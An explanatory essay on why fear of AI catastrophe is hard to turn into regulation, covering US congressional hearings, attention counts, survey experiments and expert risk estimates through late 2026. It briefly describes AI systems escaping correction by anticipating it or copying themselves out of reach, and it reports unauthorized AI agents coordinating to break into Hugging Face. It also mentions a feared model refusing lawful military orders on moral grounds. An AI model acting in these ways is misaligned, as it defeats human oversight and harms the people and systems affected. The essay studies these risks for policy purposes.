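# Why fear of an AI catastrophe is hard to turn into regulation

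## What the claim says and where it comes from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many researchers, company executives and legislators say they take that possibility seriously, but they disagree on what a law should require. By late 2026, the United States Congress had many bills on the subject and no consensus on their core ideas. A common explanation is that nobody knows of a measure that would reliably reduce the risk, so legislators who want to act have nothing definite to put in a bill.

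Discussion of the risk mostly concerns AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though the term has no agreed legal or technical definition. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

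An AI catastrophe could come from misalignment, misuse, or a mixture of the two. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large number of parameters until its output scores well, rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and a system that scores well in training may still pursue something other than what they had in mind. Alignment is the work of getting it to pursue the goals they intend. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave American state governors an example in 2017. An AI with the goal of maximizing a portfolio full of defense stocks might route a passenger jet over a conflict zone and tip off the combatants that an enemy plane was overhead. People can recover from a badly chosen goal as long as they can correct the system or switch it off. Loss of control means they no longer can, perhaps because the system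 anticipates their attempts or has copied itself out of their reach. Some researchers expect this to happen quickly if it happens, since a capable enough AI could help build a better one, which could in turn help build one better still. Misuse can happen without any misalignment, when a person or a government uses an obedient system for mass killing, for example by having it help design a pathogen.

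### What a regulation has to specify

A mitigation is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. To turn one into a regulation, drafters have to settle whom the rule binds, what triggers the duty, what those people must do, how officials judge whether they did it, and what happens if they did not. Congress could settle all five for sulfur dioxide, the gas from power plants that causes acid rain, when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, because the remedies were already familiar. Engineers had two proven ways to cut emissions, which were to burn coal with less sulfur or to install a scrubber, which washes the gas out of the exhaust.

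| What the rule must specify | Sulfur dioxide under the 1990 amendments |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Operators of fossil-fuel generating units above 25 megawatts that sell electricity |
| What triggers the duty | Each ton of sulfur dioxide that leaves the stack |
| What they must do | Hold one allowance per ton, out of a national total that Congress capped |
| How officials judge compliance | A monitor in the stack records emissions continuously, and the Environmental Protection Agency compares the year's tons with the allowances |
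| What follows a breach | A fine of $2,000 per excess ton, rising with inflation, and an equal cut in the next year's allowances |

That law was politically difficult, but it was much easier to draft because an instrument can measure the quantity that does the harm and a plant operator can buy equipment that lowers it. Rules against loss of control over AI have neither advantage. A law could order developers to align their systems, but researchers have no method that they can show will work on a system more capable than the people overseeing it, and without one the official in the fourth row has nothing to measure.

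The claim that existential risk from AI resists regulation has two parts. The first is that the policy debate is about near-term harms such as fraud, faked images, biased decisions and lost jobs. The second is that the long-term risk has no known mitigation that a law could require. Either could be true without the other. Legislators might neglect the long-term risk because they doubt it is real, in which case a proven remedy would change little, or they might believe in it but neglect it because nobody has given them workable legislation.

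The point about mitigation also needs a narrow reading. If the claim is right, Congress lacks a rule that would let a company build very capable AI and give the public good reason to think it safe. Congress could still ban the training of systems above a certain size, even if no one knows how to make them safe, and it could require companies to disclose their own test results.

### The claim in official exchanges

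The White House published a version of the argument in October 2016, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report described machines that people could neither understand nor control, leaving humanity at best no longer in control of its destiny and at worst extinct. It concluded that concerns of this kind should have "little impact on current policy".

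That conclusion rested on two premises. The first was that AGI was at least decades away. The Council took this to be the consensus of private-sector experts and agreed with it, though a footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries. The second was that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were correct. In the Council's view, government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on the longer-term ones.

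That second premise holds only as long as nobody can name a measure that is worth its cost if the fears are right and not worth it otherwise. In 2016 hardly anyone had. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, collected some of the public submissions in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, and they are revealing. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the concern, put forward four topics:

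- how to supervise a system when human feedback becomes rare
- how to build a system that has no incentive to resist interruption
- how to stop a system from gaming its stated objective
- how to infer what people want when they do not say so directly

All four are research questions. A government can fund work on them, but it cannot fine a company for not having the answers. The proposal closest to a rule came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society that reported that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence. In its submission, the society suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them.

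Some people disputed the premise about time even then. Within weeks, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that officials had understated what was coming. In July 2017, Musk objected to waiting, telling the National Governors Association that regulation normally follows a string of accidents, a public outcry and years of delay, and that with AI this would be too late. In The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future The World & Technology*, he says regulators should tell every company in the race to pause and let them continue once the regulators are convinced that it is safe, but he doesn't say what would convince the regulators.

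Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, told Musk he was surprised by a proposal to regulate "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Ducey was also unsure what policymakers could do beyond pushing for a slowdown, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Higgins, in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. Musk answered that government should first set up an agency to gain insight into the technology, then write rules. Both men thought government did not yet know enough to write the rules, but they disagreed on whether that was a reason to create an agency or to leave the matter alone.

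Earlier in the same talk, Musk had told the governors about old state laws that required someone with a lantern to walk a hundred paces ahead of a car. He meant it as a warning about regulations that nobody repeals. It also illustrates the kind of law legislators may pass when they fear a machine but have little idea how it will go wrong.

On 16 May 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a household subject, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, records the questions put to them by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk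 wing" of the AI community could use it, on purpose or by accident, to kill everybody. He then asked each witness to name two or three rules they would impose as king or queen for a day.

Montgomery began with transparency and governance. When Kennedy interrupted to ask who would govern and by which rules, she proposed defining the highest-risk uses of AI and banning some of them, as the European Union was doing in its AI Act, along with impact assessments and disclosure of training data. Kennedy told Marcus not to "just use concepts". Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and an agency that would monitor systems after release and could order a recall. He also wanted money for safety research, because he thought existing systems were bad at behaving ethically and honestly. Altman wanted a new agency to license any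 effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licenses of those who broke its standards. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, for instance on whether they could replicate themselves and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results.

Altman's answer is better than one would expect from the claim. He named a party to regulate, a trigger, a duty, a way of judging compliance and a penalty. But he left the details vague, putting no number on the scale of capabilities and describing the standard itself as percentages of performance on "question X or Y". Tests of this sort, called evaluations, are also limited to detecting dangerous abilities. A developer whose model failed would learn not to release it, which is valuable, but would not learn how to make it safe. Marcus came close to conceding this when he asked for research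 money, since there is no need to fund a search for something the law could simply require. Montgomery's list hardly addresses Kennedy's scenario of an accidental catastrophe, because a rule about uses assumes that a person chooses the use.

Other senators ran into the same difficulty. Lindsey Graham observed that the buyer of a bad ladder can sue, and that there are standards for making ladders. Altman said that was why he agreed about the need for an agency. But ladders have standards because people know how ladders fail. Chris Coons asked how a company decides that a model is safe enough to deploy. Altman replied that OpenAI had spent well over six months examining GPT-4 after training it, and had been deciding what the standards would be during the same months. Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast tool. When Altman mentioned labels on AI-generated images,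 she pointed out that labels need no license. He agreed, and said licensing was meant for what models might become on the way to AGI. The hearing thus produced a labeling rule for a present harm that could be drafted immediately, but left the rules for future harm to be worked out later by a proposed agency.

Senators then held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts. In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a policy roadmap. Its one recommendation specifically on AGI appears in the chapter on national security. The senators acknowledge great uncertainty and note that there is no wide agreement on what AGI is or the threshold for reaching it. They encourage the relevant committees to define it better, assess its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop "an appropriate policy framework based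 on that analysis". A drafter working from this could not fill in even the first row of the table, because nobody can say whom a rule on AGI binds until AGI is defined.

Elsewhere the senators were specific. They wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation, and they endorsed several bills by number. They were less specific about AI risks in general, though more so than about AGI. Experts had proposed several ways to decide which systems to regulate, including by the amount of computation behind a model and by how people use it. The senators preferred to go by capabilities, with substitute measures where tests fell short, but they left it to committees to decide which circumstances would justify mandatory evaluation before release. This vagueness is weak evidence that the risks are hard to regulate, because a roadmap doesn't need the precision of a bill, and the senators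 were just as vague about workers whom AI might displace, which is clearly a near-term problem. The AGI passage is better evidence that the Senate had not begun the analysis than that the analysis would have produced nothing.

### From a concern to a rule

In March 2025 the claim became the headline of an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (Lee, 2025) asked what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously. It started from *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* (Klein and Buchanan, 2025), an interview by Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* with Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House who thought transformative AI likely before the end of the decade. Klein complained that people announce perhaps the most transformative technology in history, two or three years off, and turn vague when asked what to do. He said nobody could quite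 explain what was needed, except maybe export controls on chips. Buchanan replied that there is no contradiction in seeing the technology coming "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, and that a government ought to understand a policy before adopting it. He defended chip controls as a good idea on almost any view, and the AI Safety Institute as a body that would leave the next administration better prepared.

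It is a reasonable defense and much the same one the Council offered in 2016, but the Council thought then that it had decades left.

Taken literally, Lee's title is too strong. There is no shortage of proposals: when the Federation of American Scientists reported on a forum it had convened in the Capitol in September 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), it included a whole "menu of policy options". What legislators lack is a proposal that most of them believe would work. The title also places the whole failure at a single point, ignorance of the remedy, when a concern has to get through several steps before it becomes a rule and can fail at any of them:

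1. Legislators have to give the long-term risk some of the time they would otherwise spend on harms their constituents already report.
2. They have to decide how much weight a catastrophe that has never happened deserves. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, advised the White House in 2016 against alarming language in the absence of any quantifiable risk, in a submission that MIRI reprinted.
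3. Someone has to know what would reduce the risk.
4. People who share the fear have to agree that a given policy would help. Some of them may think that it would make matters worse.
5. Drafters have to put the policy into words that tell a company whether the law covers it, and tell a court whether the company complied.
6. The companies and countries bound by the rule have to bear its cost while their rivals do not. Musk told the governors that a company which holds back from building AI while its competitor races ahead will be crushed. Graham made the same point about countries, telling Altman that Congress would never quite get this right unless it did something about China.

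## How much attention long-term AI risk gets from governments

The first of those steps is attention. The first half of the claim is that long-term risk gets little attention because policymakers are busy with near-term harms. Several people have tried to measure this by counting the members of Congress who talk about AGI, searching submissions to a United Nations consultation, or sorting laws by the risk they address. None of the counts is very good, but they suggest that the claim was roughly right until the middle of 2026. After that, Congress changed so quickly that the counts went out of date.

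### What people have counted

By mid-2026, 40 sitting members of Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on catastrophic AI risk, takes this figure from a tracker kept by a group called AIPN. His breakdown by party adds up to 39, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. He also says that the number has risen from a handful in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. If a handful means five, the number has doubled only three times in some forty months, or a bit less than once a year, so the faster rate could only describe a recent stretch.

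Discussing long-term AI risk also takes little commitment. The author ranks policymakers on a scale from knowing that serious people are worried to pushing for safety even when it harms their own interests. He puts about three members of Congress at the top: Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders. He warns readers to discount his argument because he runs an organization that does the kind of work he wants more of.

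A separate count from January 2026 came out lower. *What Washington says about AGI* used one language model to search the web for statements on AI by every member of Congress and a second model to score them. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and for 151 the search found nothing substantial on AI. The post lists 21 names, and its notes describe seven of them as concerned mainly or only with losing a race to China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. Both count as taking AGI seriously, though they would presumably want very different laws. The post describes the scores as noisy, and only some of them were checked by hand. The two counts also used different tests, so the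 difference between 20 in January and 40 by midyear does not show that the number doubled.

CeSIA collected the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance, and searched them for exact words. "Cyber" appeared in 518, about a third. Only 32 discussed biological risk, 15 contained "superintelligence", 15 contained "artificial general intelligence", and one contained "takeover".

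A search like this misses anyone who describes the problem in other words. In its submission, MIRI wrote of systems that might "act in ways their developers cannot reliably predict, audit, or correct", which describes loss of control without using any of the search terms. One reader of the essay had a language model look for the idea instead, and found it in 108 submissions, or 7%. The author replied that loss of control differs from existential risk, and that only nine or ten submissions mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. The distinction is fair, but 7% is the more useful figure for judging policy, because someone who wants people to be able to switch an AI system off doesn't need to mention extinction.

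The consultation is indirect evidence about governments. The head of CeSIA treats it mainly as a sample of civil society, though the African Union and the South Korean government's AI safety institute were among those that raised loss of control. The submissions may also understate what their writers believe. He describes a joint text from about ten organizations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. The text named no specific risk because the organizations worried that an official who disagreed about the risk would throw out the whole letter.

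Bills and laws are closer to what governments do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University keeps a collection of AI governance documents called AGORA, which MIT researchers have worked with CSET to sort by risk. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the model they chose to classify more than 950 documents. The risks it found most often were governance failures, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and lack of transparency. Among the least common were the welfare of AI systems, the devaluation of human effort, and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. The MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of the results also lists environmental harm and the centralization of power among the five least covered risks. Loss of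 control was neither among the most covered risks nor among the least covered.

There are good reasons not to rely on this ranking. The test covered only six documents. *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (Snorovikhina, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which updated the analysis in April 2026, calls the patterns indicative and says they need validation. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, the documents are mostly American, federal and only proposed. An earlier version of the map warns that the high rank of "governance failure" is not meaningful because the model understands the term too poorly.

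Still, the ranking doesn't suggest that legislatures are preoccupied with everyday harms. Few documents cover pollution from data centers or the devaluing of human work, which are both present-day complaints. Many cover security and transparency, which matter for near-term and long-term risks alike. Enacted laws have a different focus. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, by the CSET group that maintains the collection, covers 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came out of the annual defense authorization acts and apply to national security. In these laws, the attention that long-term risk might have received went more to defense than to deepfakes or biased hiring.

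### Why the warning is easy to put off

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has tried to explain why officials who hear the warning do so little about it. *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making* (Noosphere89, 2025) reproduces much of his essay. Eschatology is the study of the end of the world, and Clark thinks that people who go into AI policy to prevent it often fail to notice how crazy they sound. He asks the reader to imagine a senior policymaker's morning. The policymaker is already thinking about a land war in Europe, upheaval in world trade, price rises that might make politicians lose their jobs, and a looming collision between the United States and China. Next is a classified briefing on seventeen groups that are planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD says that something like a god will arrive in two years, and that everyone will die unless the policymaker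 makes it a priority now.

Agreeing that the risk is real hardly improves a policymaker's position. Even if they adopt every proposed measure and the measures work, they will have averted or delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and only a minority of the rest expected. They gain a reputation for acting, but it is very hard to know whether what they did was any good. If they ask a young PhD they have consulted before, they hear that these were the minimum steps needed to buy time and that the danger has grown since they last spoke.

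Officials' crowded schedules only partly explain why long-term AI risk gets so little attention, because wars and prices compete with every AI issue, including the near-term ones. A bigger reason is that preventing a catastrophe produces no visible success. Someone whose face appears in faked pornography can call a congressional office, and the member can later point to the law that helped. Under the acid rain program, officials could track emissions in tons each year. Nobody calls about a loss of control that hasn't happened, and a member who prevents one will have nothing comparable to point to. Clark helped found a company that builds these systems, so he is not a neutral observer of officials' failure to restrain it, but the argument doesn't depend on his neutrality.

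A 2026 House roundtable, described in an account posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, was close to what Clark describes. Members discussed fears of destruction at times, but one worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked whether it should be illegal to use a person's likeness in AI pornography. A third feared that a model might stop American forces from killing someone because it had moral objections. Elsewhere, their colleagues were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security.

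The amount of attention governments give long-term AI risk could change. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Seth Herd pointed out that staying home to avoid COVID went from a crazy idea to the default in about two weeks. Noosphere89 replied that serious job losses would probably trigger a similar shift on AI.

### The case for present harms first

International AI summits focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 summit in Paris moved away from existential risk. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, a commentary published by the Washington think tank Brookings in July 2025, welcomed officials' loss of interest. It argued that money and researchers are scarce and dangerous AI is a long way off, so governments should deal with urgent harms first while research on misalignment continues.

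The commentary cited a slowdown in progress as evidence that dangerous AI was a long way off. Bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains, and OpenAI had downgraded its planned GPT-5 to GPT-4.5. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The commentary also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

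This has aged badly. By December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described frontier models that solve complex, multistep problems independently and write their own internal code. The survey result holds up better, but it concerns whether scaling alone would be enough, and developers can try other methods. Brookings also accepted that nobody has solved misalignment and that protective measures would become necessary as general AI approached. Anyone who accepts that reasoning and thinks general AI is now closer should want governments to pay more attention to the long-term risk than they did in 2025.

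AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, reaches similar priorities without relying on a forecast. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to treating AGI as inevitable. In their view, people who assume AGI is coming argue about how to align it and stop asking which AI systems they want and who should be allowed to build them. They think this suits the companies, which can look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for the harm they do now. They also think money is buying political influence. In 2022, a fellowship run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators in charge of the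 Senate's AI forums.

If that was a purchase, the foundation got little for its money, since the senators' roadmap left AGI to the committees. The point about companies was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Worry about superintelligence did them no harm while it led only to research grants, but it has since led to a proposal to permanently ban what they are trying to build.

The two sets of concerns may also conflict less than either side claims. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Müller and Spielkamp themselves describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave a society unable to coordinate against a serious threat. On this view, a rule against a present harm also reduces long-term risk somewhat, though it would do little against a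 system that slips out of human control in a healthy democracy.

AlgorithmWatch complains that AGI gets outsized attention, while the head of CeSIA complains that hardly anyone mentions it. They cite different evidence: AlgorithmWatch points to philanthropic grants and statements by chief executives, and the head of CeSIA to meetings with officials and submissions to a consultation. AGI could easily be prominent in the grants and statements but nearly absent from the meetings and submissions.

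### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Arguments for focusing on AI's present harms often include the empirical claim that fear of a future catastrophe draws attention away from those harms. The article *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, registering their hypotheses in advance. They took real news headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ only in subject. One group read five items on existential threats, another five on immediate harms, and a third five on benefits. A control group read nothing.

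In the first study, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing different kinds of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi then worried that "capable" mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. In June they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

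People who had read the warnings rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such warnings distract people from immediate harms, the same readers should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups. The adjusted p-value allows for the large number of hypotheses, and researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance only if this value is below 0.05.

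| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

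Of the seven estimates, only the drop in perceived impact in the second study suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. That drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it shouldn't be dismissed, but the larger third study found no such effect. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction. In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm too. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

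That is decent evidence about newspaper readers but much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can worry about everything at once, whereas a Senate committee that holds one hearing gives up time for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, makes the same distinction. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Settling that would require comparing hearing schedules or budgets before and after a wave of warnings. The Senate hearing of May 2023, at least, doesn't look like a case of displacement, since the idea that got furthest there was a label for AI-generated images.

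### Congress from September to December 2026

After the Senate's closed forums, Congress paid AI little attention until 2026. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* attributes the renewed interest to Mythos, a model that Anthropic declined to release to the public because its executives considered it too powerful. At an earlier House hearing, described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members of the committee. ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, reports more than 100 briefings for members and staff and over 195,000 messages from constituents, though these figures measure the campaign's activity more than its effect on lawmakers.

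In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, coordinated over the internet to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but nobody had authorized it, and it involved many AI systems acting together, a kind of risk that had come near the bottom of the AGORA ranking. It also gave legislators a specific incident to question a company about, which Clark's policymaker had lacked.

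Hawley and Blumenthal did not send letters about the attack until the second week of September, about eight weeks after it happened. Hawley told Altman that a Senate subcommittee he leads was investigating, and Blumenthal demanded information. By then Congress had a new reason to be alarmed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, had warned that the company and its rivals were building systems they would not be able to control, and his message had gone viral. It is hard to say how much Congress would have done in response to the attack alone.

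Dozens of lawmakers were soon promoting new proposals, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Hindustan Times. On a single Wednesday, Democrat Ro Khanna of California called for a new federal regulator, Republican Anna Paulina Luna of Florida proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland urged talks with China. House Democrats were considering a select committee. Sanders had already gone further on 3 September, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

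It isn't obvious why a resignation had this effect, since company executives had been saying similar things for years. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the Hindustan Times, thought most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Other insiders backed Coxon up. Common Dreams quotes Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, who said developers believe their technology could cause human extinction but carry on, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would build it first. Job losses, which Noosphere89 had expected to be the trigger, had little to do with it.

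IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who say Coxon's resignation largely motivated legislation that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Coxon had warned about self-improving models and human extinction, but the Hindustan Times describes the bill as aimed at nuclear and biological threats that AI might enable, which are mostly a matter of misuse. A commenter on *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* with some experience of Washington gives a plausible reason for the shift. He could not name anyone who had won over a political operator by talking about superintelligence, but he had managed it himself by talking about a terrorist cell and an engineered virus.

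Soon after the bills were introduced, Cruz, who had called the danger "scary stuff" on television, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. The *Journal*'s reporters saw little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass the first federal law overseeing AI models, and Congress had not passed one by the November midterms.

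The public seemed to want something done. In a September poll by AP and the research organization NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, AP reported, though some may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills rather than long-term risk. A separate survey conducted by NORC is more relevant to that risk. In it, 77% said that AI behaving in ways its developers didn't intend was likely or already happening, according to a member of the survey team who commented on the CeSIA essay. But both surveys asked people specifically about AI. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, about 1% mentioned AI.

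Democrats won the midterms and will control Congress from January 2027. Republican leaders had mostly focused on helping the AI industry, and Democrats say they will put safeguards first. On 4 December, AP reported that several bills and drafts were circulating, some of them bipartisan, with no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. The leading ideas ranged from safety standards and outside evaluation to a kill switch. Lawmakers had not settled whether a federal law should displace state AI laws, or even whether the Senate should have a new AI committee. President Trump remained hostile to anything that might slow the industry down. One analyst suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House had published in March. Its recommendations to Congress cover protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting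 intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, but not loss of control over AI.

The claim that AI policy is about near-term harms stopped being true of the debate in Congress in September 2026. It still describes the White House framework. The laws Congress had passed also did little about long-term risk, though more of them concern defense than near-term harms. The new attention may not last, since the Senate's burst of interest in 2023 ended in a roadmap and a long lull. But while it lasts, neglect does not explain well why there is no law. In December, many members were worried about losing control of AI and had several drafts to choose from, but they could not agree on what a law should do.

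## Weighing a catastrophe that has never happened

A legislator who takes long-term AI risk seriously still has to decide how much the country should spend, or give up, to reduce it. For ordinary hazards, American agencies follow Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. It directs them to estimate the costs and benefits of a major rule and to adopt it only if the benefits justify the costs. The order doesn't bind Congress, but any company that stands to pay for a bill will ask members whether it meets the same test.

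For a rule on sulfur dioxide, analysts estimate how many tons it would keep out of the air, how many deaths that would prevent, and what preventing a death is worth. Epidemiologists can estimate the number of deaths prevented by comparing places with cleaner and dirtier air. The dollar figure comes from what people give up to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and federal agencies put it at about $10 million or more.

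That value also applies to AI, at least for people alive today. Analysts could also estimate what a rule would cost, though this is harder if the rule delays a useful technology. But they have no comparable way to find out how likely a catastrophe is without the rule, or how much the rule would reduce that likelihood. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and no neighboring cities to compare where one tried the remedy and the other didn't.

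### How far the estimates diverge

With no past AI catastrophes to study, researchers have used surveys to estimate the risk. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

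People often quote the median as the answer to a narrower question. Aaron Scher of MIRI described it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all", although the question also covered outcomes that people would survive. Only about 10% of the 19,874 invited researchers replied, and the survey probably underrepresents those at frontier companies, who now publish less. The answers depend heavily on wording. Respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098.

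The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts in May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the results, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progress is slow and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-related extinction at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a forecaster with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%.

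Some of the most alarming estimates come from people who build AI systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was a personal view and that Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low.

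| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | No date | 10% |
| Experts, median, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, median, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts, median, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
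| Superforecasters, median, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

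### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore these numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, their essay in AI as Normal Technology, compares them with estimates that deserve trust. Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often a huge one should occur. Forecasters of AI extinction have to rely on personal judgment, because nothing similar enough has ever happened and nobody has a comparable theory for losing control of an AI system. In the 2022 tournament, the high end of the AI experts' estimates was at least a hundred times the low end of the superforecasters', even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

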